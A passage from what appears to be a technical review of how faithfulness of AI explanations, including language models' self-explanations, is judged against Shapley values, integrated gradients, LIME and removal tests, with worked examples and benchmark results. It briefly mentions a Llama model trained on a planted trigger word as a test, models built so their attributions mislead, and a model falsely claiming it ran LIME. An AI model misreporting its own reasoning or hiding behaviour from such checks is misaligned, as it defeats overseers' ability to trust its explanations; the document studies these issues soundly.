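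"Direction" means different things in the credit audit and in AlMarri and colleagues' three-task study. In the three-task study, a positive direction meant that higher values of a feature went with higher SHAP values. In the audit, it meant that an applicant's value for the feature raised the risk compared with the background. For an applicant with little debt, "more debt raises the risk" and "this person's debt lowered the risk" can both be true.

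Pratama and Tseng also ranked the 17 features by average importance under each of their two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but random choices would share 5.9 on average. SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three. The rank correlation over the eight shared features was 0.43, which was not statistically significant with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. An explanation that correctly reported LIME's top three would therefore match only one of SHAP's. Averaging the scores doesn't resolve this, because the combined ranking may match neither method.

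### Guiding explanations with attributions, and training for fidelity

Teofili and colleagues used self-explanations to reduce the number of tokens needed to compute explanations. Their method, ELLMER, collects a model's self-explanations under three prompts and keeps the features that most often appear near the top. A method such as CERTA then tests only those features. In the removal test, ELLMER paired with CERTA did almost as well as CERTA alone, with an average difference of 0.01. Teofili and colleagues report the reduction in tokens as up to tenfold in one part of the paper and ten- to a hundredfold in another.

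This is good evidence that self-explanations often point to the right part of the input, even if their scores are inaccurate. But ELLMER's output isn't an independent standard for judging those self-explanations. If a model leaves out a feature that mattered, ELLMER may never test that feature, and its scores would repeat the omission.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also trains the model to explain itself better, but without using an attribution. At each training step, the model answers and explains both an original input and a copy with an insertion. Reinforcement learning then rewards explanations that mention the insertion if it changed the answer and omit it if it didn't.

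The rule approximates an existing measure, the correlation between whether insertions changed the answer and whether the explanations mentioned them. If 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of those and 10 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.58. This target needs no removal rule or baseline input, because every test input is a complete text. But it tests only whether the model reports the inserted material, and a model could learn to do that without becoming more accurate about the rest of the input.

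Training a model's explanations to match an attribution would cover the whole input but would make the attribution a less reliable test. A model that learned to name the features with the highest SHAP values would agree with SHAP because it was trained to, even where SHAP's removal rule misrepresents how the model handles ordinary text. To find out whether fidelity had improved, the evaluator would need a test that the training did not use. The same applies to the "pseudo-ground-truth explanations" that earlier researchers used as training targets.

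### Whether such tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing fidelity tests, most of which alter the input and compare outputs, are unsuitable for self-explanations. It gives three reasons:

- A language model may give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run proves little.
- Small changes in spacing or punctuation can alter an answer, so a changed answer doesn't show that the removed word mattered for its meaning.
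- A model may rely on what it learned in training instead of on the input, and may refuse to answer or behave oddly when the text becomes unnatural.

Huang and colleagues had raised a related problem in 2023. ChatGPT gave its confidence in round numbers, which often didn't change when a single word was removed. They thought this might be a limitation of the tests more than of the model, since people can't say how much one word in a long sentence affected their judgement either.

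Two of these objections, random variation and sensitivity to wording, mean that a Shapley reference takes more computation, because the evaluator has to average over several answers and several versions of the prompt. Token probabilities, where available, solve the problem of round numbers. The reference can also show when the model relies on its training instead of the text. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.90 with all the words removed and 0.92 with all of them present. The Shapley scores then add up to 0.02, so the text had little net effect, and an explanation that credits the answer to a particular phrase is suspect. *From Plausible to Actionable* itself accepts that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation.

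The position paper also objects that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. This objection is stronger against removing one word at a time than against Shapley values, which account for interactions by averaging over coalitions. The objection about unnatural text is harder to answer for Shapley values, because most coalitions leave out a large part of the sentence.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which appeared five months before the position paper, offers a more basic reply. It judges explanations by how well they help an observer predict the model's answers. Like LIME, it treats the explanation as a simple model of a complex one, but it can use complete, natural questions as test inputs. The position paper excludes such tests from its discussion on the grounds that they are based on fidelity and plausibility. Yet it says that nobody can safely act on an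 unfaithful explanation, so its proposal to judge explanations by their usefulness still requires some test of fidelity.

### What the studies held constant

The studies differ in whose explanation they judged, what it explained and whether they compared it with a computed attribution at all:

| Study | Who explained | What they explained | How the study judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcalabescu and Frank | The model that answered | Each answer | Shapley estimates for the answer and for the explanation's text |
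| Huang and colleagues | The model that answered | Each answer | Agreement with LIME and occlusion, and removal tests |
| AlMarri and colleagues, three tasks | The model that answered | Features in general | Directions from SHAP values over 250 cases |
| AlMarri and colleagues, loans only | The model that answered | Two features in general | SHAP plots |
| Teofili and colleagues | The model that answered | Each decision | The same removal test for self-explanations and computed ones |
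| Pratama and Tseng | A separate model | One decision | Averaged SHAP and LIME scores |

*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of how models rate the quality of teaching, compares language models' rankings of sentences with SHAP scores that appear to come from a different, pretrained model. Disagreement could mean that the two models rely on different sentences, even if each explanation is accurate. The study also tests the rankings and the SHAP scores with matched deletions, which provides a second kind of evidence.

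The results can't be combined into an overall rate of faithful self-explanations. A 57% match on the direction of features, a cosine similarity of 0.84 and an area of 0.15 under a removal curve measure different things, and the models range from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even within one study, the explanation and the reference may come from different prompts. AlMarri and colleagues asked for probabilities and directions separately, while Huang and colleagues and Teofili and colleagues got the answer and the explanation in one reply. Using one reply is better because asking for an explanation can change the answer.

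None of the studies in the table compared the content of a model's explanation of a particular answer with Shapley values or integrated gradients computed on the same model for the same answer. Huang and colleagues came closest. They judged a model's own scores for a particular answer against attributions for that answer, but they computed those attributions with LIME and occlusion.

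## When agreement or disagreement with the reference misleads

A faithful explanation may score low when compared with a reference attribution, and an unfaithful one may score high. Sampling noise, too few integration steps or a badly chosen measure of agreement can cause either error. Both errors can also occur when the evaluator has computed the reference exactly, because the explanation may describe a different aspect of the model's behavior than the reference does.

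### What a score shows about small changes

Many explanations include a claim about what would happen if a feature changed a little, such as "a higher income would have improved your chances". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot, in general, confirm or refute such claims.

To see why, we can replace the term 0.4·x3 in the running model with a function h(x3) made of two straight pieces that meet at x3 = 0.8. The input to explain is still (1,1,1), the baseline is still (0,0,0), and the model's output at the input stays at 1.4 throughout. Since x3 doesn't interact with the other features, both methods give it a score of h(1) − h(0).

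| Value of h at 0 | Effect of raising x3 slightly from 1 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original model) | Output rises | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Output rises | 0 |
| 1 | Output rises | −0.6 |
| 0 | Output falls | 0.4 |

The top three models are identical wherever x3 is 0.8 or more. The explanation "raising x3 slightly would raise the output" is true of all three and false of the fourth. An evaluator who took the sign of the score as the right answer would wrongly reject this explanation for the third model and wrongly accept it for the fourth.

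The general proof works the same way and covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Completeness then fixes the score as the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline inputs. We can get any score we like by leaving the function unchanged near the input and changing the slope of a straight piece farther away until the average gives that score.

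We can build a rising model and a falling model with the same score. A rule that uses only the score to tell them apart must treat them the same, so its lowest success rate on rising models plus its lowest success rate on falling models is at most 100%, a total that tossing a coin also reaches.

The theorem needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the claim is about, and one distant training row is enough. The possible models must also include ones with the tilted pieces, which ReLU neural networks of moderate size can represent. The theorem still holds if the model's steepness is limited. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the result for Shapley values with independent draws, and expect a similar one to hold for conditional draws.

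We can answer the question with a plain gradient when the change is small enough, because the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at the input. Shapley values and integrated gradients are sensitive to distant inputs because they satisfy completeness.

### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open how often the problem arises. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of models with one feature:

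f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

Here n is at least 2, a has a standard normal distribution, and the input is x = 1. Over the background distribution, x has mean 0 and xⁿ has mean m, which is between 1/2 and 1. The slope at the input is n·a − 1, and any complete method gives x a score of a·(1 − m) − 1.

The slope is positive when a exceeds 1/n, but the score is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − m). When a is between these two values, raising x raises the output even though x has a negative score. For example, if n is 2, m is 0.5 and a is 1, the slope is 1 and the score is −0.5. With this n and m, the sign is wrong for 28.6% of models. Larger values of n or m increase the error rate, but it can't reach 50% because the error occurs only when a is positive. Bilodeau and colleagues give the range of error rates as 25% to 50%.

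Those rates depend on a hand-picked family, so the experiments on trained networks are better evidence about practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

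SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but only on some of the tabular datasets, and every method was close to guessing on the images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum value.

Some of these failures may come from rough calculation. The integrated gradients used only 20 steps, and on images, SHAP masked groups of pixels, but the test concerned single pixels. The tests also concerned the effects of small changes, which neither method measures directly.

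The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the same slope holds everywhere. It also doesn't show that training produces networks whose behaviour far from an input is unrelated to their behaviour near it. Claims about the difference from the baseline are unaffected. For example, "Compared with zero, x3 added 0.4" is true of the fourth model in the table, even though raising x3 further would lower the output.

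### What a score shows about other inputs

People often use an explanation of one decision to predict others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked whether a user can learn anything about other decisions from an attribution that they couldn't learn from the prediction alone. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that make the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the models that also have the observed attribution. The attribution is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

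Shapley values with independent draws don't restrict the outputs a decision tree of unlimited depth can produce on a finite sample. They depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the one explained, and a deep enough tree can keep all of these unchanged whatever its outputs on the sample. This holds even if the user sees the Shapley values for any finite number of inputs. If the user knows that the tree has at most K levels of splits, however, the Shapley values become informative, because such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves and can't produce arbitrary outputs on a large sample.

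By this standard, gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but they become informative if the user knows that the function's slope is limited and can't change too quickly.

Günther and colleagues judge attributions by what a user can rule out with certainty. An attribution that fails this standard may still support a good guess, so their results don't make attributions useless. The results cover only tabular data, not language models. They mean that an explanation can match the Shapley reference perfectly for one applicant without showing how the model treats the next, unless we also know something about how complex the model is.

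### A credit notice that omits the most useful correction

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose these reasons. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as payment history, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

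*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example where this leaves out the factors the applicant most needs to know about. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

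| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. An explanation that named credit history and utilisation would have no overlap with the Shapley reference's top two.

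Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a case that Shanklin and colleagues describe. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place because of the other, so neither factor gets any credit, even though together they account for the whole penalty.

Two models can have the same Shapley values but differ in what happens when an applicant corrects one factor. If one model applies a penalty of 4 only when two factors are both present, and another applies it when either is present, then for an applicant with both factors, compared with a baseline of neither, each factor accounts for 2 of the penalty in both models. Correcting one factor removes the whole penalty in the first model and none of it in the second. An applicant would want to know whether correcting one factor would help, but comparing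 an explanation with the Shapley values can't show whether the explanation gets this right.

The choice of reference profile matters too. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one close to the threshold for approval, because the notice should show where the application fell short. Official guidance supports them, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. It is unclear from the guidance how to treat interactions. Lenders have to accurately describe the factors they used, but they don't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant.

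### Fidelity as an incompletely specified requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that fidelity is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it.

To show what different tests assume, they rewrote eight published measures of fidelity in a common form. Each measure is defined by which altered inputs it uses, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the results are combined. Jay DeYoung and colleagues published two of the eight, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in 2020. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output falls when the features named by the explanation are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only those features are kept.

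Choosing the features with the largest Shapley values turns out to be equivalent to doing best on one particular test of this kind:

1. Draw a group of features at random, using KernelSHAP's weights.
2. Replace the group with baseline values and record how far the output falls.
3. Record what share of the explanation's named features are in the group.
4. Over many such groups, calculate the correlation between the fall and the share.

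Shanklin and colleagues proved that when explanations name the same number of features, the one with the higher average Shapley value always has the higher correlation. In the running model, the six possible groups have equal weight. The second column below shows the test results, and the other columns show results for DeYoung and colleagues' measures, stated so that higher is better.

| Features named | Correlation | Output lost without them | Output left with only them |
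|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Shapley values and sufficiency both rank x1 and x2 as the top pair, while comprehensiveness ranks that pair last. Removing x1 already eliminates the product, so also removing x2 has no further effect, whereas removing x3 lowers the output by another 0.4. An explanation that names x1 and x3 would score worse against the Shapley reference even if it was meant as the true claim that the output would have been zero without those two features.

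More samples would not make these measures agree, because each one is exact for the claim it tests. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to justify a choice of test by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Choosing a Shapley reference needs the same justification, since it amounts to choosing one of these tests.

### Kumar and colleagues' objections

An earlier paper, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), questioned whether the Shapley axioms suit models at all. The Shapley value is unique only if we accept additivity, which the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein called "not nearly so innocent" as the symmetry and null player axioms. Without additivity, we could divide the total equally among the features that ever affect the payoff, which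 would give each 0.467 in the running model. This rule satisfies the other three axioms, so they alone don't justify ranking x1 and x2 above x3.

Additivity is natural for a model that is a sum, but Kumar and colleagues find that it gives uninformative results for a product. Suppose a model multiplies several independent features that each average 0. If any feature is missing, the average output is 0, so all the features get equal shares whatever their values. With values of 10, 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. An explanation that singles out the extreme value of 10 would disagree with this reference. The equal split is still defensible, because removing any one of the three features would make the average output 0.

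Another of their examples anticipates the impossibility theorem. The model is f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2. Someone who raised x further because of this positive value would lower the output, which is already at its maximum.

With conditional draws, duplicating a feature can change the Shapley values even though the model stays the same. Suppose A and B are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs A·B. At the input (1,1), each has a Shapley value of 0.375. If we add a column C that is an exact copy of B, A's value rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each. An explanation that calls A and B equally important would match the first reference but not the second. Independent draws avoid this by giving C zero, but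 they test the model on combinations that never occur.

In 2019, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed a repair that counts only the orders that add causes before their effects. If B causes C, then C gets zero. But with equal weight on the three orders that remain, A still gets 0.417 and B gets 0.333, so adding the copy still changes the other scores. The repair also requires knowing what causes what, and Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation.

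Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly offered a different defence in 2019. They use an attribution to explain why the model gave this output instead of its output for a chosen comparison input, which makes the score's meaning clear. Kumar and colleagues reply that the score still doesn't correspond to any action a person could take, because it averages the effects of a change over many coalitions of features, only one of which matches the person's actual situation.

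### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have pressed a more radical objection since 2023. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the others take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero while irrelevant ones do not. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

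| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is (1,1). Setting x1 to 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The payoff is the average output when the chosen features are fixed at 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, it is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 1.25 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x1 first raises the payoff by 0.25, and fixing it second lowers the payoff by 0.25, so its Shapley value, the average of these changes, is 0. The Shapley value of x2 is 0.25.

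In one small model, the explanation "the output was 1 because x1 was 1" is correct, but the reference gives x1 no credit. The reference gives x2 the most credit, so an explanation that wrongly named x2 would agree with it.

The model does respond to x1, but the Shapley value of x1 is zero because its effects cancel when we average them over the baseline inputs. The value is 0.5 with a baseline of (0,0), −0.5 with (0,1), and 0 with the other two. The 0.25 for x2 is also calculated correctly. It reflects how far x2 moves the output from its average when x1 is unknown, not which features guarantee the output.

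*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues add examples with continuous features, including a model whose output has no jumps. These results show that such models exist, but not how common they are among trained models. *A Refutation* leaves that question to later research.

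The group has changed its diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributed the problem solely to the payoff, not to the Shapley value itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a new payoff, which is 1 if a coalition's values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

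After this repair, the scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and they depend on how far we let the output vary. Suppose each feature of the running model can be 0 or 1. Guaranteeing an output of exactly 1.4 requires fixing all three features, so each gets 1/3. If we accept any output within 0.5 of 1.4, fixing x1 and x2 is enough, and the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Such scores suit the claim "these values were enough to determine the answer" better than claims about how much each feature contributed.

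Checking the guarantee on every possible input is impractical for complex models, so the group's software, nuSHAP, looks for exceptions in a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using rank-biased overlap for the top five features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on iris flower measurements to 0 on handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the smaller datasets. Low overlap also doesn't show that SHAP calculates its own quantity badly, because we would expect it from two scores that measure different things.

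### Agreement from shared defects

Agreement between an explanation and a reference is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. With the baseline input (0,1,0), which hides the effect of x2 in the running model, Shapley values, integrated gradients and removing one feature at a time all give x1, x2 and x3 scores of 1, 0 and 0.4. An explanation that names x1 and x3 but omits x2 therefore agrees fully with all three methods.

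Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem is more general. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they construct one model with that behaviour on which every complete and linear method gives that score. In the altered running model whose output falls as x3 rises, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give x3 a score of 0.4, so the second method adds nothing for someone deciding whether to raise x3. Agreement among several methods is therefore weaker evidence of fidelity, at least when the methods share the axioms that cause the error.

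Methods without those axioms can still share a defect if they rely on the same altered inputs. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion can all work by blanking out words, so if a model reacts to the blanks themselves, all three may credit the same irrelevant words. An explanation under test that was also made by blanking out words would agree with them for the same reason.

Developers can also build models deliberately so that their attributions mislead, as earlier work that Günther and colleagues cite has shown.

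### The right features with a false account of the process

An explanation can name the right features with the right scores and still misdescribe what the model did with them. For the running model, the explanation "x1 and x2 each added 0.5 independently, and x3 added 0.4" matches the Shapley reference on every measure. But it is false, because x1 and x2 contribute only as a product. Someone who believed it would expect the output to fall by 0.5 without x1, when it falls by 1. The explanation would be true of the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.4·x3, which has the same Shapley values as the running model when the baseline is all zeros.

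Integrated gradients would expose this error, since its scores for the two models differ. But neither method can distinguish between two ways of computing the same function. One program might square x2 and multiply the result by x1, while another adds logarithms and exponentiates the sum when the inputs are positive, with a separate rule for zeros. If the two programs give the same output for every input, each method gives them the same scores. The explanation "The model squared x2 and multiplied it by x1" would be true of the first program and false of the second, but it would agree equally well with the reference scores for both.

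Shanklin and colleagues distinguish two standards of faithfulness. The first requires that the model's internal computation run through what the explanation describes. The second requires that the model's outputs respond to altered inputs as the explanation claims. All eight measures they analysed use the second standard, as do comparisons with Shapley values or integrated gradients.

This limit matters most for self-explanations, which usually describe a process as well as naming features. When ChatGPT-5 scored the fields of product records and then generated the claim that it had run LIME, comparing its scores with a reference could have tested the scores but not the claim. Similarly, a lender's model might generate the explanation that it considered an applicant's postcode because of local house prices. A high Shapley value for the postcode would support the part about the postcode mattering,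 but the value would be just as high if the model had used the postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

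## Checking the reference before relying on it

An evaluator can catch some of these problems before scoring any explanation. The checks below start with quick tests of the software and end with tests of the explanation's claims. They come after the completeness and convergence checks described earlier, which can show that a calculation is accurate but not that it measures the right thing.

### Models with a known answer

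The simplest test model is a weighted sum. If a feature has weight c, value x and baseline value b, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give it a score of c·(x − b). If the software returns anything else, it is using the wrong baseline input, explaining the wrong output or has a bug. But a weighted sum has no interactions, so this test can't show how the software divides an interaction's effect among features.

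Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used linear models to test measures of fidelity. They applied KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients to linear models and small neural networks under four baselines: each feature's median, a sample of training data, five cases from the opposite class and the five most similar cases. For the linear models, they took weight times value as the true explanation, which is correct only for a baseline of zero. For a feature with a weight of 0.4, a value of 1 and a median of 0.5, the correct attribution under the median baseline is 0.2, but their formula gives 0.4.

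Researchers tested three measures by shuffling a growing share of the true explanations among the inputs, so that more and more of them were paired with the wrong input. Only one measure's scores got steadily worse, as they should. It tracks the model's performance as the evaluator alters features in order of importance. Another, which slightly changes only the top features, did not fall steadily. The third gives better scores to explanations that resemble the others, and its scores hardly changed until more than half the explanations were mismatched. An evaluator can run the same test on any measure before using it.

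For more complex models, knowing the rule behind the training data is not enough, because an accurate model may have learned a different one. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both correctly, and still did so when given only the edge objects, but it did no better than chance when given only the central ones. A faithful explanation of this network would leave out the central objects, and anyone checking it against the dataset's "right answer" would count that as an error.

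Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. The network counts the pixels of several foreground colours and picks the most common colour, so each coloured pixel counts for its own colour and against the others. They scored attributions by F1, which combines the share of credit that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant credit that the method finds, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the images' background, a dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel). It failed with a black baseline, although the two shades are hard to tell apart. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but failed to identify which ones counted for the answer and which counted against it. DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values, so exact values might not have had this fault.

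Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks that each follow one simple rule, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. The table gives mean squared errors from the benchmark's expected scores:

| Rule | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A switch changes another feature's weight | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
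| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| AND | 0 | 0.010 | 0.355 |
| OR | 0 | 0.010 | 0.352 |

Some of these errors come from how the benchmark defines the right answer. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch is off and 3 when it is on. With x = 1, the switch on and a baseline of zeros, the benchmark's correct scores are 3 for x and 0 for the switch, which is the result of adding the switch before x. Adding x first gives 1 and 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 2 and 1, so the benchmark counts even exact Shapley values as wrong. Integrated gradients matched the benchmark's scores on the hand-built network, but on networks trained to follow the same rule its error was 0.084, close to the 0.074 for Shapley sampling.

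The gap between the two Shapley estimators is more worrying. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its use of a linear model. But KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values for any model when it includes every coalition, and the AND and OR networks have only ten features, or 1,024 coalitions. If both estimators used the same baseline, the errors more likely came from sampling too few coalitions.

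The model from the running example also works as a unit test. We know the exact answer under each definition, so the test avoids the problem of a single order. With a baseline of zeros, the software should return 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for Shapley values and 0.333, 0.667 and 0.4 for integrated gradients.

Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a rare trigger word. A good attribution should give nearly all the positive credit to that word. Removing one token at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. On a version with gentler training, no method scored above 0.08, but the order was the same. A planted trigger is an unusually simple rule, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a method works on ordinary text. But integrated gradients failed the test with a blank token as its baseline,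 which is a strong reason not to use that version as the reference for a similar model.

### Scrambling the weights

The 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. The evaluator replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively from the output layer down, or in one layer while the others stay trained. The attributions should then change, because the network no longer contains what it learned. Sarpong and Commey describe a companion test in which the evaluator trains the model on shuffled labels and again expects different attributions. They regard passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

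According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), integrated gradients fails the layer-by-layer test if the evaluator ignores the signs of the scores and passes if the evaluator keeps them. Suppose, for example, that the scrambling reversed the sign of every weight in the running model. Every score would change sign, but an evaluator who compared only absolute values would see no difference.

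The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image model's built-in explanation map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches had fallen to 0.109, about what chance would give. For integrated gradients, cosine similarity fell further, to 0.628.

Whether a method passes can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, although it was one of the best-known failures in the original test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a method called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of a network were replaced with noise. *Shortcomings* argues that a method can fail such tests for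 reasons other than ignoring the weights, so this apparent failure may not mean that SplitLRP ignores them.

KernelSHAP can pass a randomisation test too easily. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) fully randomised a network, the output no longer depended on the image patches, so KernelSHAP gave every patch the same score. The paper set the similarity to the original explanation to 0 by convention. This result shows that KernelSHAP responds when a model stops using its input, but not that it divides credit correctly when the model does use it.

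Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on the function the network computes, so for them the test mainly catches software faults, such as reusing stored payoffs from the original model. The test also requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't run it on a hosted model.

### Removing the highest-scored features

Removal tests, such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, check the reference against the model's behaviour. A large drop in output when the top features are removed may mean little, because removing almost anything can damage the input. In the running model, setting x1 and x2 to zero lowers the output of 1.4 by 1.0, which is less than the average drop of 1.27 over the three possible pairs.

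Basu and Chakraborty built ICE around such comparisons. For each explanation, ICE keeps the top 20% of tokens, alters the rest and calculates

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with the full text − score with empty text)

It repeats this for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats.

ICE also alters the other tokens both by deleting them and by replacing them with tokens from other texts. In one example, a film review scored 0.78 for positive sentiment, and empty text scored 0.50. With everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" deleted, the score was 0.72, so the two words retained 79% of the signal and beat 92% of random sets. When the other tokens were replaced instead, the two words retained 39% and beat 68%.

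Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions on seven language models and four tasks. They counted a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. For attention, the win rate crossed that threshold in 5 of 28 cases when they switched from deletion to replacement. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random, although six of these were within three points of 50%.

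ICE and plain comprehensiveness scores led to different verdicts in 44% of cases when applied to explanations of written reasoning. In 92% of those cases, the plain score was favourable and the ICE result was not.

ICE's results for integrated gradients come from BERT, an older and smaller language model. On five datasets, no individual explanation was significantly better than random. However, the test was strict. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so after the correction for testing 500 examples, at least 50 explanations had to beat every random set before any counted as significant.

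Zhang and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs distort removal tests. They gave their hand-built network extra channels that respond unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle, then compared each removal test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking based on the known answer. Without the extra channels, the rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion, which adds features back starting with the highest-scored. With the extra channels, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02.

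Removal tests can also be circular. If a test replaces missing features the same way as the Shapley reference, it uses the same payoffs. Comprehensiveness is the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the coalition without the top features, and sufficiency is the payoff of the top features alone. If the replacement value causes odd model outputs, they then affect both the reference and the test.

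Suppose the output of the model in the running example also fell by 0.7 whenever x3 was exactly 0, a value that no real case has. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value of x3 rises from 0.4 to 1.1, which makes it the top feature. A removal test that sets features to zero also ranks x3 first, because the output falls by 1.1 when x3 is removed and by 1.0 when either x1 or x2 is removed. Setting each feature to 0.5 in turn lowers the output by 0.5 for x1, 0.75 for x2 and 0.2 for x3. A removal test is therefore more informative if it uses a different replacement rule from the reference. If the reference does well under both rules, its success is unlikely to be caused by the model's odd reaction to one replacement value.

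### Asking the model directly

An evaluator can test many claims in an explanation without a reference, by working out what each claim implies about the model's output on a changed input and then running the model on that input. For small changes, this is also safer than relying on a reference, because of the impossibility theorem for Shapley values and integrated gradients.

| Claim about the running model at (1,1,1) | Query | Predicted | Actual |
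|---|---|---|---|
| Raising x3 slightly raises the output | (1, 1, 1.1) | Above 1.4 | 1.44 |
| x1 and x2 each added 0.5 independently | (0, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

One query is enough to expose the second claim, which a comparison with the Shapley values could not.

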